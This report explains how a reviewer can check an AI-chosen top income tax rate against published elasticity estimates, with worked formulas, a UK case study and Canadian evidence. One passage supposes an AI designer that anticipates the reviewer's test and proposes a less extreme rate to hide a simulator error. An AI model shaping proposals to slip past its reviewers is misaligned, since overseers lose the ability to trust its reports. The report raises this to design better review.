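# Checking AI-chosen policy rates against published elasticity estimates

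## How a simulated tax rate comes to depend on one behavioral number

Governments use computer models of the economy to estimate how a tax change would affect revenue, work and inequality. Usually a person proposes the change, but an AI system can instead try many tax rates in the model and return the one that scores best on a stated goal, such as revenue or average wellbeing. The same procedure works for tariffs and subsidies. In this report, the AI system is the *designer*, the model is the *simulator*, and the person or body that examines the proposal before anyone adopts it is the *reviewer*.

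A tax rate may score well only because the simulated taxpayers tolerate it, even though real ones would not. The *range check* is a simple test for this. The reviewer works out how strongly people would have to respond to taxes for the proposed rate to be the right one, and compares that figure with what economists have measured. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the check on AI designers, so the case for it rests on tax theory, worked arithmetic and evidence from neighboring fields. The income tax on top earners is a good place to start because the theory there reduces to a formula with three numbers, only one of which describes how people behave.

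Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a designer and a simulator of this kind. Their simulated taxpayers gather resources, trade and build houses in a small two-dimensional world. Each taxpayer is a neural network that learns by trial and error to get as much after-tax income as it can for as little labor as possible. Another network, the planner, sets the tax rate in each income bracket and learns to maximize a measure of social welfare. In a simpler economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as standard theory prescribes. In one four-taxpayer version of the larger world, its schedule scored 8 percent higher than the theoretical one on a utilitarian measure of welfare. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying any of this to a real economy.

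In the larger simulated world, the taxpayers' responsiveness comes from what they have learned to do. Nobody enters it as a number, so a reviewer who searched the code for the assumption would not find it.

### The elasticity of taxable income

Economists use one number, the *elasticity of taxable income* (written e below), to summarize how reported income responds to tax rates. It is the percentage change in reported income when the share of an extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps rises by one percent.

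Take a surgeon who reports $1,000,000 a year and faces a tax rate of 50 percent on her last dollar. She keeps 50 cents of it. If the rate goes up to 60 percent she keeps 40 cents, which is a fifth less. With an elasticity of 0.45, her reported income falls to about $904,000. With an elasticity of 0.05 it falls only to about $989,000. (The calculation multiplies her income by 0.8 raised to the power e.)

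The surgeon might have cut her hours, found more deductions or hidden some income. The elasticity combines all of these responses. *The Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Neisser, 2021) lists changes in work, legal avoidance and illegal evasion among the responses the elasticity covers. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2011) adds bargaining over pay, since an executive has less reason to fight for a raise when most of it goes to tax.

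This breadth makes the elasticity easy to get wrong. A simulator can model how people choose their working hours reasonably well and still produce too low an elasticity, because its simulated people cannot postpone a bonus or move income into a company. The published estimates do not immediately settle the correct value either, because they vary widely, as Neisser found after collecting 1,720 of them from 61 studies.

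### Deriving the best top rate

*Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates* (Saez 2000) gives the standard derivation. It starts from some tax rate on income above a high threshold, raises it very slightly, and adds up the consequences. The rate was too low if the total is positive, too high if it is negative, and optimal if it is zero.

Suppose the top bracket begins at $400,000 and the people in it earn $1.2 million on average. The government raises the top rate from 60 to 61 percent.

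The first effect is mechanical. If nobody changes their behavior, the average top earner pays an extra 1 percent on the $800,000 above the threshold, so the government gains $8,000 per person.

But people change their behavior. They now keep 39 cents of an extra dollar instead of 40, a drop of 2.5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.45, reported income falls by 0.45 times that, or 1.125 percent. On $1.2 million, that is $13,500. The government was collecting 60 cents of each of those dollars, so it loses about $8,100.

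There is also a welfare loss, because top earners pay the $8,000. This loss is multiplied by the *welfare weight* g, the social value of an extra dollar for top earners relative to the average person. If g is 0.25, the loss counts as $2,000. At least for a small change, the $13,500 drop in income adds almost nothing to the welfare loss, because the last dollar earned was only just worth the effort to the taxpayer.

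When g is zero, the government gains $8,000 and loses $8,100, so a top rate of 60 percent is very slightly too high.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Write t for the tax rate, b for the threshold, z for the average income of people above it, and dt for the small increase. Per top earner:

- mechanical gain: M = (z − b) dt
- behavioral loss: B = e z t/(1 − t) dt
- welfare loss: gM

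These cancel when (1 − g)M = B. Dividing both sides by (z − b) dt, and writing a for z/(z − b), gives

1 − g = a e t/(1 − t)

and solving for t gives the best top rate:

**t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a e)**

The new symbol a is the *Pareto parameter*, which describes how thin the top of the income distribution is. A high value means that few people earn far more than the threshold. In the example, it is $1.2 million divided by $800,000, or 1.5. It multiplies the elasticity because the top rate applies only to the $800,000 above the threshold, while the behavioral response applies to the whole $1.2 million. Lundberg (2024) writes in *Top Income Taxation* that the Pareto parameter amplifies the behavioral response.

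A reviewer can calculate a from tax statistics without any theory of behavior. For the top federal bracket in the United States in 2021, Lundberg gets 1.57 from a threshold of $628,300 and an average income of about $1.73 million. The value depends on the data used. Saez found a value of about 2 for American wage income in 1992 and 1993. With an elasticity of 0.45 and g at zero, raising a from 1.5 to 2 lowers the best rate from 60 to 53 percent.

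The welfare weight, g, is a value judgment that data cannot settle. At g = 1, a dollar counts as much in a top earner's hands as in anyone else's, and the formula gives a top rate of zero. If the top earner's dollar counts for nothing (g = 0), the formula gives the rate that raises the most revenue from top earners. Many common welfare criteria give a weight close to zero. For example, if the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to what a person consumes, someone who consumes 25 times the average has a weight of 0.04, which lowers the 60 percent rate by about one percentage point. Lundberg objects that the weight is not constant, because a heavy tax reduces what top earners consume and so raises the value of their last dollar. The examples here use g = 0 and do not account for this effect.

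People whom a tax makes poorer may work harder to make up for the lost income. The full formula in Saez allows for this effect, but the version above assumes it is negligible. That assumption is common, largely because, as Neisser notes, studies rarely report how big the effect is.

The value of a comes from tax records and the value of g from ethics or politics, so the simulator's account of how people behave affects the recommended rate only through e.

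### What a wrong elasticity costs

Now suppose the true elasticity e is 0.45, but simulated taxpayers respond with an elasticity of 0.05. In this simulator, raising the rate from 60 to 61 percent reduces reported income by only $1,500. The government loses $900 of revenue from that response, so it keeps $7,100 of the extra $8,000. A designer that tries higher and higher rates will keep finding gains until it reaches the rate the formula gives for the wrong elasticity, which is 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.05), or about 93 percent.

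To see what this costs, the reviewer needs the revenue at every rate and not only at the best one. Lundberg proves that revenue from the top bracket is proportional to

t(1 − t)^(ae)

In the model, each person has a potential income, which is what they would report if there were no tax. At a tax rate t, they report that amount multiplied by (1 − t)^e. Raising the rate therefore shrinks all top incomes in the same proportion, and some people drop out of the top bracket. Top incomes follow a Pareto distribution fairly closely, which implies that the share of people who remain above the threshold is (1 − t)^(ae) and that their average income does not change with the rate. They pay on average t times a fixed amount, and multiplying this by the number of people gives the expression above. It peaks at t = 1/(1 + ae), which is the earlier formula with g set to zero.

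The table applies this to the running example, with a = 1.5 and an assumed current top rate of 50 percent. Today's revenue is set to 100 in both columns, on the assumption that the simulator reproduces it correctly.

| Top rate | Revenue in the simulator (e = 0.05) | Actual revenue (e = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 118 | 103 |
| 70% | 135 | 99 |
| 80% | 149 | 86 |
| 90% | 160 | 61 |
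| 93% | 160 | 49 |

Revenue halves at a 93 percent rate, although the designer reports that it will rise by 60 percent. The government collects about 52 percent less than it would have at the revenue-maximizing rate of about 60 percent.

Overstating the elasticity loses much less revenue than understating it, because revenue rises gradually as the tax rate approaches the best rate and falls steeply above it. A simulator that overstates the elasticity by the same amount, at 0.85, recommends a rate of 44 percent, and the government loses about 8 percent of the attainable revenue. Lundberg tabulates a similar case, with ae at 0.6 instead of 0.675. In that case, a country with a 90 percent top rate could raise 53 percent more from the bracket by moving to the best rate, and a country at 40 percent could raise 18 percent more.

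These figures are illustrations, and their general shape seems more reliable than the exact percentages. They assume that everyone has the same elasticity and that it stays constant from 50 to 93 percent, which is a strong assumption for any estimate based on ordinary tax reforms. They also ignore people who leave the country or shift income into other tax bases.

### Why optimization finds the error

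A designer that optimizes in a simulator is more likely than one choosing at random to settle on a tax rate where the simulator's errors matter, so bad luck is not the only explanation for the 0.05.

Smith and Winkler (2006) explain the basic mechanism in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose somebody estimates the value of several options, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If they then pick the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be too high, even if nobody intended to inflate it. This happens because picking the highest estimate selects both for good options and for errors in their favor.

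The effect can be large. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with a random error whose standard deviation is one, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the best option is more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the original paper, found a mistake in their simulation and showed that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than first reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 on average, not 0.22.

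The tax example differs from this in one respect. Its elasticity of 0.05 is a flaw in the model, so averaging more data through the same model would not remove it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study this kind of error in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They built an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, and arranged it so that no assignment could do better than a random one. They then followed the usual practice of fitting a model to past data, choosing the assignment that the model rates best, and using a model to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain in employment was stable at about 60 percent, although the true gain was zero. They also show that using separate data to choose the policy and to judge it does not reliably help, because both models can be wrong in the same direction.

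The real refugee programs may still produce gains, and Bastani and colleagues report that one of the teams they criticized has since established gains by a method that does not rely on such a model. But the experiment shows that a large and stable predicted benefit is weak evidence when the same sort of model both made the choices and evaluated them. A 60 percent revenue gain that a designer reports from its own simulator is weak evidence for the same reason.

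*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that a model can fit its training data very well and still lead an optimizer to a policy whose predicted value is far above its true value. In the table, the simulator is exactly right at 50 percent, where the country has data. Its error grows as the rate moves away from 50 percent, and the optimizer picks the rate with the largest predicted gain, which in this case also has the largest error. More data from the present policy would not necessarily expose the problem. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) studies real systems that drift away from the simulator over time, and finds that a change in the response to an unused action can be detected only by departing from the current policy. Experimenting with a top tax rate in this way would be expensive.

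Engineers met the same problem earlier with robots. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how controllers trained in a flawed physics simulator learn to exploit its flaws and can then damage the real robot. They say any optimization method will exploit such flaws whenever doing so improves the simulated score.

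This is a tendency, and individual cases can go the other way. With an assumed elasticity of 0.6, the simulator would have recommended a rate of 53 percent and predicted a revenue gain of 0.3 percent. The real gain would have been larger, about 1.5 percent.

### Exploitation with and without intent

*Simulator exploitation* means choosing a policy whose predicted benefit comes from an error in the simulator, whether or not the designer intends it. The designer in the running example does this unintentionally. It chooses a 93 percent tax rate because that rate maximizes revenue in a simulator that models people's behavior incorrectly. It does not model anyone reviewing the rate afterwards, so it has no reason to make the rate look reasonable.

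Suppose instead that the designer can predict how the reviewer will test the rate and is still maximizing simulated revenue. It could propose 80 percent. In the simulator, this gives up only about 7 percent of the revenue available at 93 percent, and the elasticity needed to justify it is 0.17, which looks much more plausible than 0.05. This would be strategic exploitation, because most of the predicted benefit would still come from the simulator's error, but the error would be less apparent from the rate.

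The distinction matters because the evidence above concerns the unintended kind. Smith and Winkler describe a statistical effect of choosing the highest estimate, and the optimizers that Bastani and colleagues and Muratore and colleagues studied were not optimizing to get past a reviewer. A test that works well when errors are visible in the proposed rate can work poorly against a designer that hides the signs of them.

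### The range check

The check itself has three steps.

1. The reviewer takes the proposed rate and runs the formula backwards to find the *implied elasticity*, the value of e at which that rate would be optimal. A top rate of 93 percent, with a = 1.5 and g = 0, gives back 0.05.
2. The reviewer settles on a *published range*, an interval of elasticities that empirical studies make plausible.
3. If the implied elasticity lies outside the published range, the reviewer flags the policy for further examination.

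The reviewer can do all of this without access to the simulator, using the proposed rate, the Pareto parameter, a stated welfare weight and the empirical literature. This is useful when the simulator resembles the one that Zheng and colleagues built and nobody wrote the elasticity down. The elasticity of 0.05 in the running example is low, but whether it is low enough to flag depends on where the reviewer sets the bottom of the range, and the studies leave considerable room for disagreement about that.

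## What published estimates say about how people respond to taxes

Published estimates disagree partly because countries and groups of taxpayers differ. Much of the rest of the disagreement comes from the methods researchers use to estimate what a person would have earned under a different tax rate, which nobody can observe.

### How economists estimate the elasticity

Most studies compare people whose tax rate changed in a reform with people whose rate stayed the same. Suppose a government raises the top rate from 40 to 50 percent. Top earners used to keep 60 cents of an extra dollar and now keep 50, a drop of 16.7 percent. Over the next three years their reported income grows by 5 percent, while incomes just below the threshold grow by 10 percent. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same pace, the reform lowered top earners' reported income by about 4.5 percent. Dividing 4.5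 by 16.7 gives an elasticity of 0.27.

A person's income also affects their tax rate, since a raise may move them into a higher bracket. Comparing rates and incomes directly would mix this effect with the response to the tax. Most studies therefore use an *instrument*, a variable that changes the tax rate but does not depend on how the person responded to the reform. The usual instrument is the change in the tax rate that each person would have faced if their income had stayed where it was before the reform.

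This does not fully solve the problem, because incomes fluctuate. Suppose a lawyer who normally earns $300,000 wins a large case and earns $600,000 in the year before a reform, then returns to $300,000 the next year. If the reform raised taxes on incomes above $400,000, she appears to have halved her income to avoid the tax. If it lowered them, she appears to have earned less because her taxes fell. Long-run trends can also bias the estimate. If top incomes are already growing when a government cuts top rates, the estimate comes out too high.

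Researchers add *income controls* to predict how each person's income would have changed without the reform. The simplest control uses only the person's income before the reform. A more flexible one lets the trend differ between ten income groups, and a version by Kopczuk separates a person's usual income from temporary deviations. Weber instead bases the instrument on income from an earlier year, so that a single unusual year matters less. Neisser, who reviews these methods, considers it unclear which income control is right. A crude control leaves in income changes unrelated to taxes, while a very flexible one can remove part of the response to taxes.

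The United Kingdom's 50 percent tax rate illustrates how much such choices matter. In April 2010 the government raised the rate on income above £150,000 from 40 to 50 percent. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, estimated that people above the threshold declared £116 billion in the year before the change and £87 billion in the year after, as the BBC reported in *Budget 2012* (2012). Taken at face value, that is a 25 percent drop in declared income for a 16.7 percent drop in the share of each extra pound that people kept, or an elasticity of 1.5.

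Much of the drop was due to timing. *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate* (Browne and Phillips, 2017) reports that the government had announced the increase a year ahead, and taxpayers moved about £18 billion of income into the last year at 40 percent. To calculate the elasticity, HMRC had to estimate how much of this income would otherwise have appeared in the following year. It also used share prices and the incomes of people earning between £115,000 and £150,000 to predict what top incomes would have been without the reform. In 2012, it estimated the elasticity at 0.48.

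Browne and Phillips repeated the analysis with more complete data and a similar method. They got 0.31 from the first year of the new rate and 0.83 from the second. When they changed the assumption about which years the shifted income came from, the figures rose to 0.58 and 0.95. All four estimates describe the same taxpayers and the same reform, and their margins of error are so wide that they do not differ significantly from one another, or even from zero.

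### What Neisser found in 1,720 estimates

A *meta-regression* treats each published estimate as a data point and measures how the estimates vary with the methods and circumstances of the studies. Neisser published one on the elasticity of taxable income in the *Economic Journal* in 2021. She found 203 potential studies and kept the 61 that reported their own estimates, used comparable methods and gave enough information to judge the estimates' precision. She left out studies of how taxpayers cluster around tax thresholds, because they measure something different.

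Some of the 1,720 estimates use income before tax deductions, and others use income after them. The estimates for income before deductions have a mean of 0.287 and a median of 0.185, compared with 0.403 and 0.353 for income after deductions. The after-deduction estimates are higher because they include people who respond to a tax increase by claiming more deductions. About 90 percent of all the estimates lie between −1 and 1, mostly above zero, but a reviewer who used that whole range would accept almost any tax rate.

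Neisser then calculates what an average study would find with each of six common combinations of methods, giving precise estimates more weight.

| Instrument | Income control | Before deductions | After deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, incomes three years apart | Prior income | 0.073 | 0.445 |
| Standard, incomes three years apart | Separate trends by income group | 0.053 | 0.345 |
| Standard, incomes three years apart | Usual and temporary income | 0.056 | 0.074 |
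| Earlier-year income, two years apart | Prior income | 0.120 | 0.887 |
| Earlier-year income, two years apart | Separate trends by income group | 0.100 | 0.787 |
| Earlier-year income, two years apart | Usual and temporary income | 0.103 | 0.516 |

The before-deduction averages run from 0.053 to 0.120. The after-deduction averages run from 0.074 to 0.827 in the text of Neisser's working paper, but the upper end is 0.887 in her table, which matches the sum of her coefficients. Using 0.827 as the upper end, she calculates revenue-maximizing tax rates from about 45 to 90 percent.

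The first three rows differ only in the income control, yet the after-deduction elasticity falls from 0.445 to 0.074. This spread seems to come largely from an unresolved disagreement about methods, so more studies of the same kinds would not necessarily narrow it. The before-deduction figures vary much less. They are all well below the simple mean of 0.287, partly because precise estimates tend to be lower and get more weight here.

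Studies published after 2010 report lower elasticities than those from the previous decade, by about 0.2 for income before deductions and 0.5 for income after deductions, even when Neisser accounts for differences in method. The gap is smaller and less certain when she includes all her controls at once. Estimates from before 2001 are higher than those from either later period, so a reviewer who relied on them would probably set the range too high.

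### Results that go unreported

Researchers usually run many versions of an analysis and publish only some of them. They may leave out results that are statistically insignificant or look implausible, and the published estimates are then a biased sample of what they found.

Neisser finds several signs of selective reporting. Without selection, the ratios of estimates to their standard errors should be smoothly distributed. In her data, unusually many ratios are around 2, where results conventionally start to count as statistically significant, and unusually few are just below it. The pattern is stronger for after-deduction elasticities, which economists usually use in optimal-tax formulas. It is also stronger in journal articles than in working papers.

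She also compares the size of the estimates with their precision. Imprecise estimates should be too high about as often as too low, so they should scatter evenly around the precise ones. The estimates for income before deductions do not, because many of the negative ones are missing. A negative elasticity means that people report more income when the government takes a larger share of it, and researchers may not trust such a result enough to publish it. Leaving these results out raises the average.

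For after-deduction elasticities, the direction of the bias is less clear. Researchers seem to favor estimates between 0 and 0.4 over those between 0.4 and 0.8, possibly because a well-known study by Gruber and Saez had found 0.4. Estimates also cluster between 0.7 and 1, which suggests a reluctance to report anything above 1. Neisser concludes that the bias runs both ways but is mainly downward. The statistical evidence for a downward bias is fairly weak, however. In her basic test, the size of an after-deduction estimate is practically unrelated to its precision, and a clear downward bias appears only when she accounts for the journal's prestige. Bad data or weak methods can produce similar patterns without anyone hiding a result.

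Selective reporting can also make the literature look more settled than it is. Neisser quotes a handbook chapter in which Piketty and Saez call an elasticity of 0.25 realistic, 0.5 high and 1 extreme. If researchers drop results that conflict with such judgments, the remaining estimates will seem to support those judgments. A reviewer who relies on both the estimates and the experts' judgments is partly counting the same opinion twice.

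### Why the elasticity depends on the tax system

Even a perfect study would measure only how people responded under one tax system. Neisser cites Slemrod and Kopczuk (2002), who emphasize that the elasticity is considerably larger where the law offers more deductions. Governments write the rules on deductions, so they partly control the elasticity.

Suppose the surgeon who reports $1,000,000 responds to a tax rate increase from 50 to 60 percent by earning $30,000 less and paying $40,000 into a tax-deductible pension. Her taxable income falls by $70,000, an elasticity of about 0.33. If the government abolishes the deduction and she finds no substitute for it, her taxable income falls by only $30,000 and the elasticity is about 0.14, even though her willingness to work is the same.

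Enforcement has a similar effect. People have fewer chances to understate their income when employers and banks report it to the tax authority. Neisser finds lower before-deduction elasticities in countries that rely more on taxes with this kind of reporting, and higher ones where more people are self-employed. Neither factor is related to after-deduction elasticities, perhaps because most deductions are reported only by the taxpayer.

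After-deduction elasticities are about 0.08 higher for each additional percentage point of total income that goes to the top 1 percent. Neisser suspects this is at least partly an error in the original studies. Past tax cuts may have widened the income distribution in ways the studies' income controls do not fully capture, which would make the estimated response too large.

The elasticity can therefore change within one country. Browne and Phillips point out that the United Kingdom has abolished tax relief on mortgage interest and life insurance premiums since the 1980s, which probably lowered the elasticity, while globalization may have raised it by making it easier for high earners to work abroad. This matters for the range check because, if a designer proposes a higher tax rate together with fewer deductions, an elasticity below most published estimates could be correct.

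### Estimates for top earners

An average elasticity for all taxpayers is a poor guide to the top tax rate, because people with high incomes usually respond more. Perrault (2024) reviews several Canadian estimates for this group in *Costing personal income tax changes*, a paper for the Parliamentary Budget Officer. For the top 1 percent, the Department of Finance found an elasticity of 0.62 to 0.72 in 2010, and Milligan and Smart found 0.69 in 2015. Smart later found only 0.21 for the top 1 percent when he studied a 2016 federal tax increase, although a slightly different version of his analysis gave about 0.8 for the top 0.1 percent.

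Differences in study design may explain part of the drop from 0.69 to 0.21. Milligan and Smart compared provinces with different tax rates, so their estimate includes income that people moved from one province to another. A national tax increase gives people no reason to do that. Smart's later study also looked at the third year after the reform, when income shifting between years had less influence.

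A newer study of the provinces finds a much higher elasticity. Dufour-Simard, Michaud and Smart (2025), in *Is the Elasticity of Taxable Income Mostly an Income Effect?*, use tax increases in four large Canadian provinces between 2013 and 2016. They compare people with similar earlier incomes in provinces that did and did not raise taxes, and use years without a reform to remove each province's normal income fluctuations. They estimate an elasticity of 0.10 for people with incomes below C$200,000 and 0.98 for people with incomes above that.

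They then separate the response to how much a person keeps of the last dollar earned from the response to how much the total tax bill goes up. The tax increases started at different income levels in different provinces, so the same rise in the top rate could add more to the bill in one province than in another. Once they account for the size of the bill, the elasticity falls to 0.59 for incomes above C$200,000 and is 0.17 for incomes below that. Raising a person's average tax rate by one percentage point lowers reported income by a further 2.4 percent.

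The simplest theory predicts the opposite, that people should work more when a tax makes them poorer. Dufour-Simard and colleagues suggest that a larger bill may encourage tax avoidance, or that people are more likely to notice it. The 2026 version of the paper, *Salience and the Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Dufour, Michaud and Smart), puts more weight on the second explanation. According to a summary on TaxProf Blog (2026), a top bracket that starts at a lower income exposes more income to the higher rate, which makes the increase easier to notice.

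Other evidence supports the simpler theory. *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation*, a University of Chicago working paper, reports an elasticity for high earners of about 0.45 excluding the effect of being poorer, and 0.3 including it. The second figure is lower because people make up for some of the income they lose to the tax.

For a reviewer interested only in revenue, the total response matters, whatever its cause. But if the response depends on the size of the tax bill, an estimate from a bracket starting at C$200,000 may not apply to one starting at C$1 million.

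People can also respond to a tax by moving income so that it is taxed in a different way. In *How do Top Earners Respond to Taxation?*, Giaccobasso, Bergolo and colleagues (2025) found that, after one tax reform, people who left the personal labor income tax mostly moved their income into corporate or capital income. The government still collects some tax on that income, usually at a lower rate, so the elasticity of personal taxable income alone overstates the loss of revenue.

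### The values that governments use

Official forecasters have to settle on specific numbers despite all this. Perrault collects several of them.

| Body | Lower incomes | Top earners |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Budget Responsibility, UK (2024) | 0.05 between £50,000 and £60,000 | 0.5 above £150,000 |
| Parliamentary Budget Officer, Canada (2024) | 0.1 in the lowest three brackets | 0.38 in the top bracket |
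| Parliamentary Budget Office, Australia (2020) | 0 below the top bracket | 0.2 in the top bracket |
| Tax Policy Center, US (2022) | rises with income | 0.2 to 0.25 for the top 0.1 percent |

With these values, the Tax Policy Center, a private research group, gets revenue estimates close to those of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, which does not publish its own elasticities. The Dutch forecasting agency simply halves the revenue it expects from a tax increase on incomes above €120,000.

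Small differences within the range from 0.2 to 0.5 can have large consequences, even though the range looks narrow next to the academic estimates. In 2010 the British government assumed an elasticity of 0.35 and expected the 50 percent rate to raise about £2.7 billion a year. After HMRC's study, the Office for Budget Responsibility accepted 0.45 and reduced the expected revenue to £0.6 billion, as it explains in *The additional rate of income tax*. The government then cut the rate to 45 percent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimates in *50p tax* that this cut cost about £100 million if the elasticity was 0.45 and £700 million if it was 0.35. At 0.55, the cut would have raised revenue, and all three values are within the margin of error.

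The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) also publishes elasticities, but they measure how much people change their work when their pay changes. Reichling and Whalen, in *Review of Estimates of the Frisch Elasticity of Labor Supply*, describe how the office arrived at a range of 0.27 to 0.53, with a central value of 0.40. That value is almost identical to Neisser's after-deduction mean of 0.403, but this is a coincidence. The CBO's figure leaves out deductions and other kinds of avoidance, and it measures the response to a one-time, temporary change in pay. People can move work into a year when it pays unusually well, but they can't respond this way to a permanent tax rate.

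An earlier CBO figure comes closer to measuring the response to a permanent tax, although it still covers only work. Mankiw (2007), in *CBO on Supply-side Economics*, quotes an elasticity of 0.14 from a 2007 CBO report and argues that it is too low. A reviewer who put 0.14 and 0.40 into the same range would be combining estimates that measure different things.

### Building a published range

The reviewer first has to decide whose behavior matters. For a tax on the top 1 percent, estimates for that group are better than an average over all taxpayers, even though fewer such estimates exist. The group should not be too broad, since Smart's estimates for the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent differ by a factor of almost four.

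Governments tax income after deductions, so the after-deduction elasticity is usually the right one for predicting revenue. Neisser's averages for before-deduction income start at 0.053, so a simulator's elasticity of 0.05 would look almost normal compared with those studies. If the proposal also abolishes deductions, an elasticity estimated before the change may be too high. The reviewer should also allow for income that moves to another tax.

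The time horizon can raise or lower the estimates. Estimates from the first year often include income that people moved to avoid the increase, as in the United Kingdom, which makes the response look larger than it is. Over decades, a higher tax may also affect education, careers and investment. Perrault notes that there is no agreement on the size of these effects, and that the Canadian office mostly ignores them because its forecasts cover five years. He also warns that the elasticity works best for small reforms, and a jump from 50 to 93 percent is a large one.

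Estimates from the reviewer's own country are preferable if its tax rules have not changed much. Otherwise, estimates from a country with similar deductions and enforcement may be a better guide than domestic ones from thirty years ago. The level of government also matters, because moving income to another province is easier than moving it abroad.

Selective reporting is hard to correct for because the direction of the bias depends on whether income is measured before or after deductions. Before-deduction estimates are probably too high on average, which is a reason to lower that range. After-deduction estimates may be too low, but the evidence is weak, so a reviewer could reasonably leave them uncorrected and report how a correction would change the result.

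The reviewer also has to choose between a range of best estimates and one that includes their margins of error. The second reflects the uncertainty better, but with estimates as imprecise as the British ones, it would extend down to zero and the check would never flag a rate as too high. The reviewer should ideally make all these choices before seeing the proposed tax rate, because afterwards they could be made to justify almost any verdict.

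For a national tax on the top 1 percent, a reviewer who relies on the Canadian studies might use a range of about 0.2 to 1. One who prefers the official values would use 0.2 to 0.5, and one who accepts every method in Neisser's table would use 0.07 to 0.89. The simulator's elasticity of 0.05 is below all three ranges, but only 0.02 below the last.

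## The elasticity that a proposed rate implies

A reviewer who has settled on a published range still needs an elasticity to compare with it, and a proposal for an 80 percent top rate does not come with one. The condition behind the optimal-rate formula, 1 − g = a e t/(1 − t), supplies it. Solving that equation for t gives the best rate for a known elasticity. Solving it for e gives the elasticity at which a known rate would be the best one:

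**e = (1 − g)(1 − t) / (a t)**

At a rate of 80 percent, with a = 1.5 and g = 0, the implied elasticity is 0.2 divided by 1.2, or 0.17. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Its last column uses a = 2, roughly the value that Piketty and colleagues give for continental Europe and Japan, where top incomes are less concentrated than in the United States.

| Proposed top rate | Implied elasticity, a = 1.5 | Implied elasticity, a = 2 |
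|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 73% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 93% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

As the proposed rate rises from 40 to 50 percent, the implied elasticity drops by a third of a point. From 80 to 90 percent it drops by only a tenth of a point, but that is more than half of its value at 80 percent. At very high rates, a small change in the proposed rate can therefore determine whether the implied elasticity falls inside a range that starts near zero.

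The rate in the formula must be the total share of an extra dollar that goes to tax. In 2011 the top federal income tax rate in the United States was 35 percent, but Piketty and colleagues put the total at 42.5 percent once other taxes are included. The federal rate alone implies an elasticity of 1.24, and the total implies 0.90.

Sales taxes matter too, because they reduce what after-tax income can buy. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, combine an income tax rate t and a sales tax rate s into a single rate of (t + s)/(1 + s). A 75 percent income tax alone implies an elasticity of 0.22. Adding a 20 percent sales tax raises the combined rate to 79 percent and lowers the implied elasticity to 0.18. If the published range starts at 0.2, the proposed rate passes the check when the sales tax is left out and is flagged when it is included.

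### What the inversion assumes

The calculation assumes that the designer optimized, that the reviewer knows its objective, and that the formula describes the policy. Zheng and colleagues ran their tax experiments for a different purpose, but the experiments are relevant to all three assumptions.

An AI designer is more likely than a parliament to have optimized its rates, because it is trained only to find the highest score. The planner of Zheng and colleagues came close to the theoretical optimum in their simplest economy. But it could only choose rates in steps of five percentage points, and its training deliberately kept some randomness in its choices so that it would continue exploring.

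Limiting rates to multiples of five makes the implied elasticity only slightly less precise. In the running example, where the goal is revenue, 90 percent is the best multiple of five for any elasticity between about 0.05 and 0.09, and 60 percent is the best for any elasticity between 0.40 and 0.49.

An optimizer that stops slightly short of the best score is more of a problem, because revenue changes little near its peak. If the simulator's elasticity is 0.45, an optimizer that gets within 1 percent of maximum revenue could propose any rate from about 54 to 65 percent, which implies an elasticity anywhere from 0.57 down to 0.36. If the simulator's elasticity is 0.05, the same tolerance allows rates from 89 to 96 percent and implied elasticities from 0.08 down to 0.03. The most permissive range from the published estimates started at 0.07, so an optimizer that stops short might pass the check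 where a perfect one would fail. It seems better to report the implied elasticity as an interval whose width depends on how well the optimizer converged.

If the designer stops at a legal maximum, it may not have reached a peak. It might have chosen a higher rate without the cap, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the simulator's elasticity.

The objective affects the implied elasticity through g. A reviewer who assumes g = 0 when the designer used 0.25 will infer an elasticity of 0.44 instead of 0.33 from a 60 percent rate. Zheng and colleagues published their welfare weights, which were inversely proportional to income, so anyone can calculate g for their planner. They also trained planners to maximize the product of equality and total income, a goal that implies welfare weights without stating them. Under their measure of equality, one more coin for the richest taxpayer raises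 total income by one coin and lowers equality just enough to leave the product unchanged, so g for that person is zero. With ten taxpayers, the two goals led to visibly different tax schedules in the same simulated world. A reviewer who used the same g to invert both would probably infer two different elasticities for the same population.

The formula is the weakest of the three assumptions. In their larger simulated world, Zheng and colleagues measured an elasticity of about 0.87 by imposing a range of flat tax rates and recording total income under each. They then put many elasticities into the formula, trained the taxpayers under each resulting schedule, and found that welfare was highest under the schedule for an elasticity of about 3. A reviewer who used the formula to infer the elasticity from that schedule would get about 3, more than three times the measured value.

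Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this gap to trade. When the tax rate in the second-highest bracket rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices and sales fall, and the two least skilled taxpayers lose income even though their own tax rate has not changed. The formula omits these losses, so it gives too high a rate for any given elasticity. When used to infer the elasticity from a sensible rate, it therefore gives too high an elasticity. This weakens the range check, because a simulator with very unresponsive taxpayers could still produce a moderate rate if it also had strong trade spillovers.

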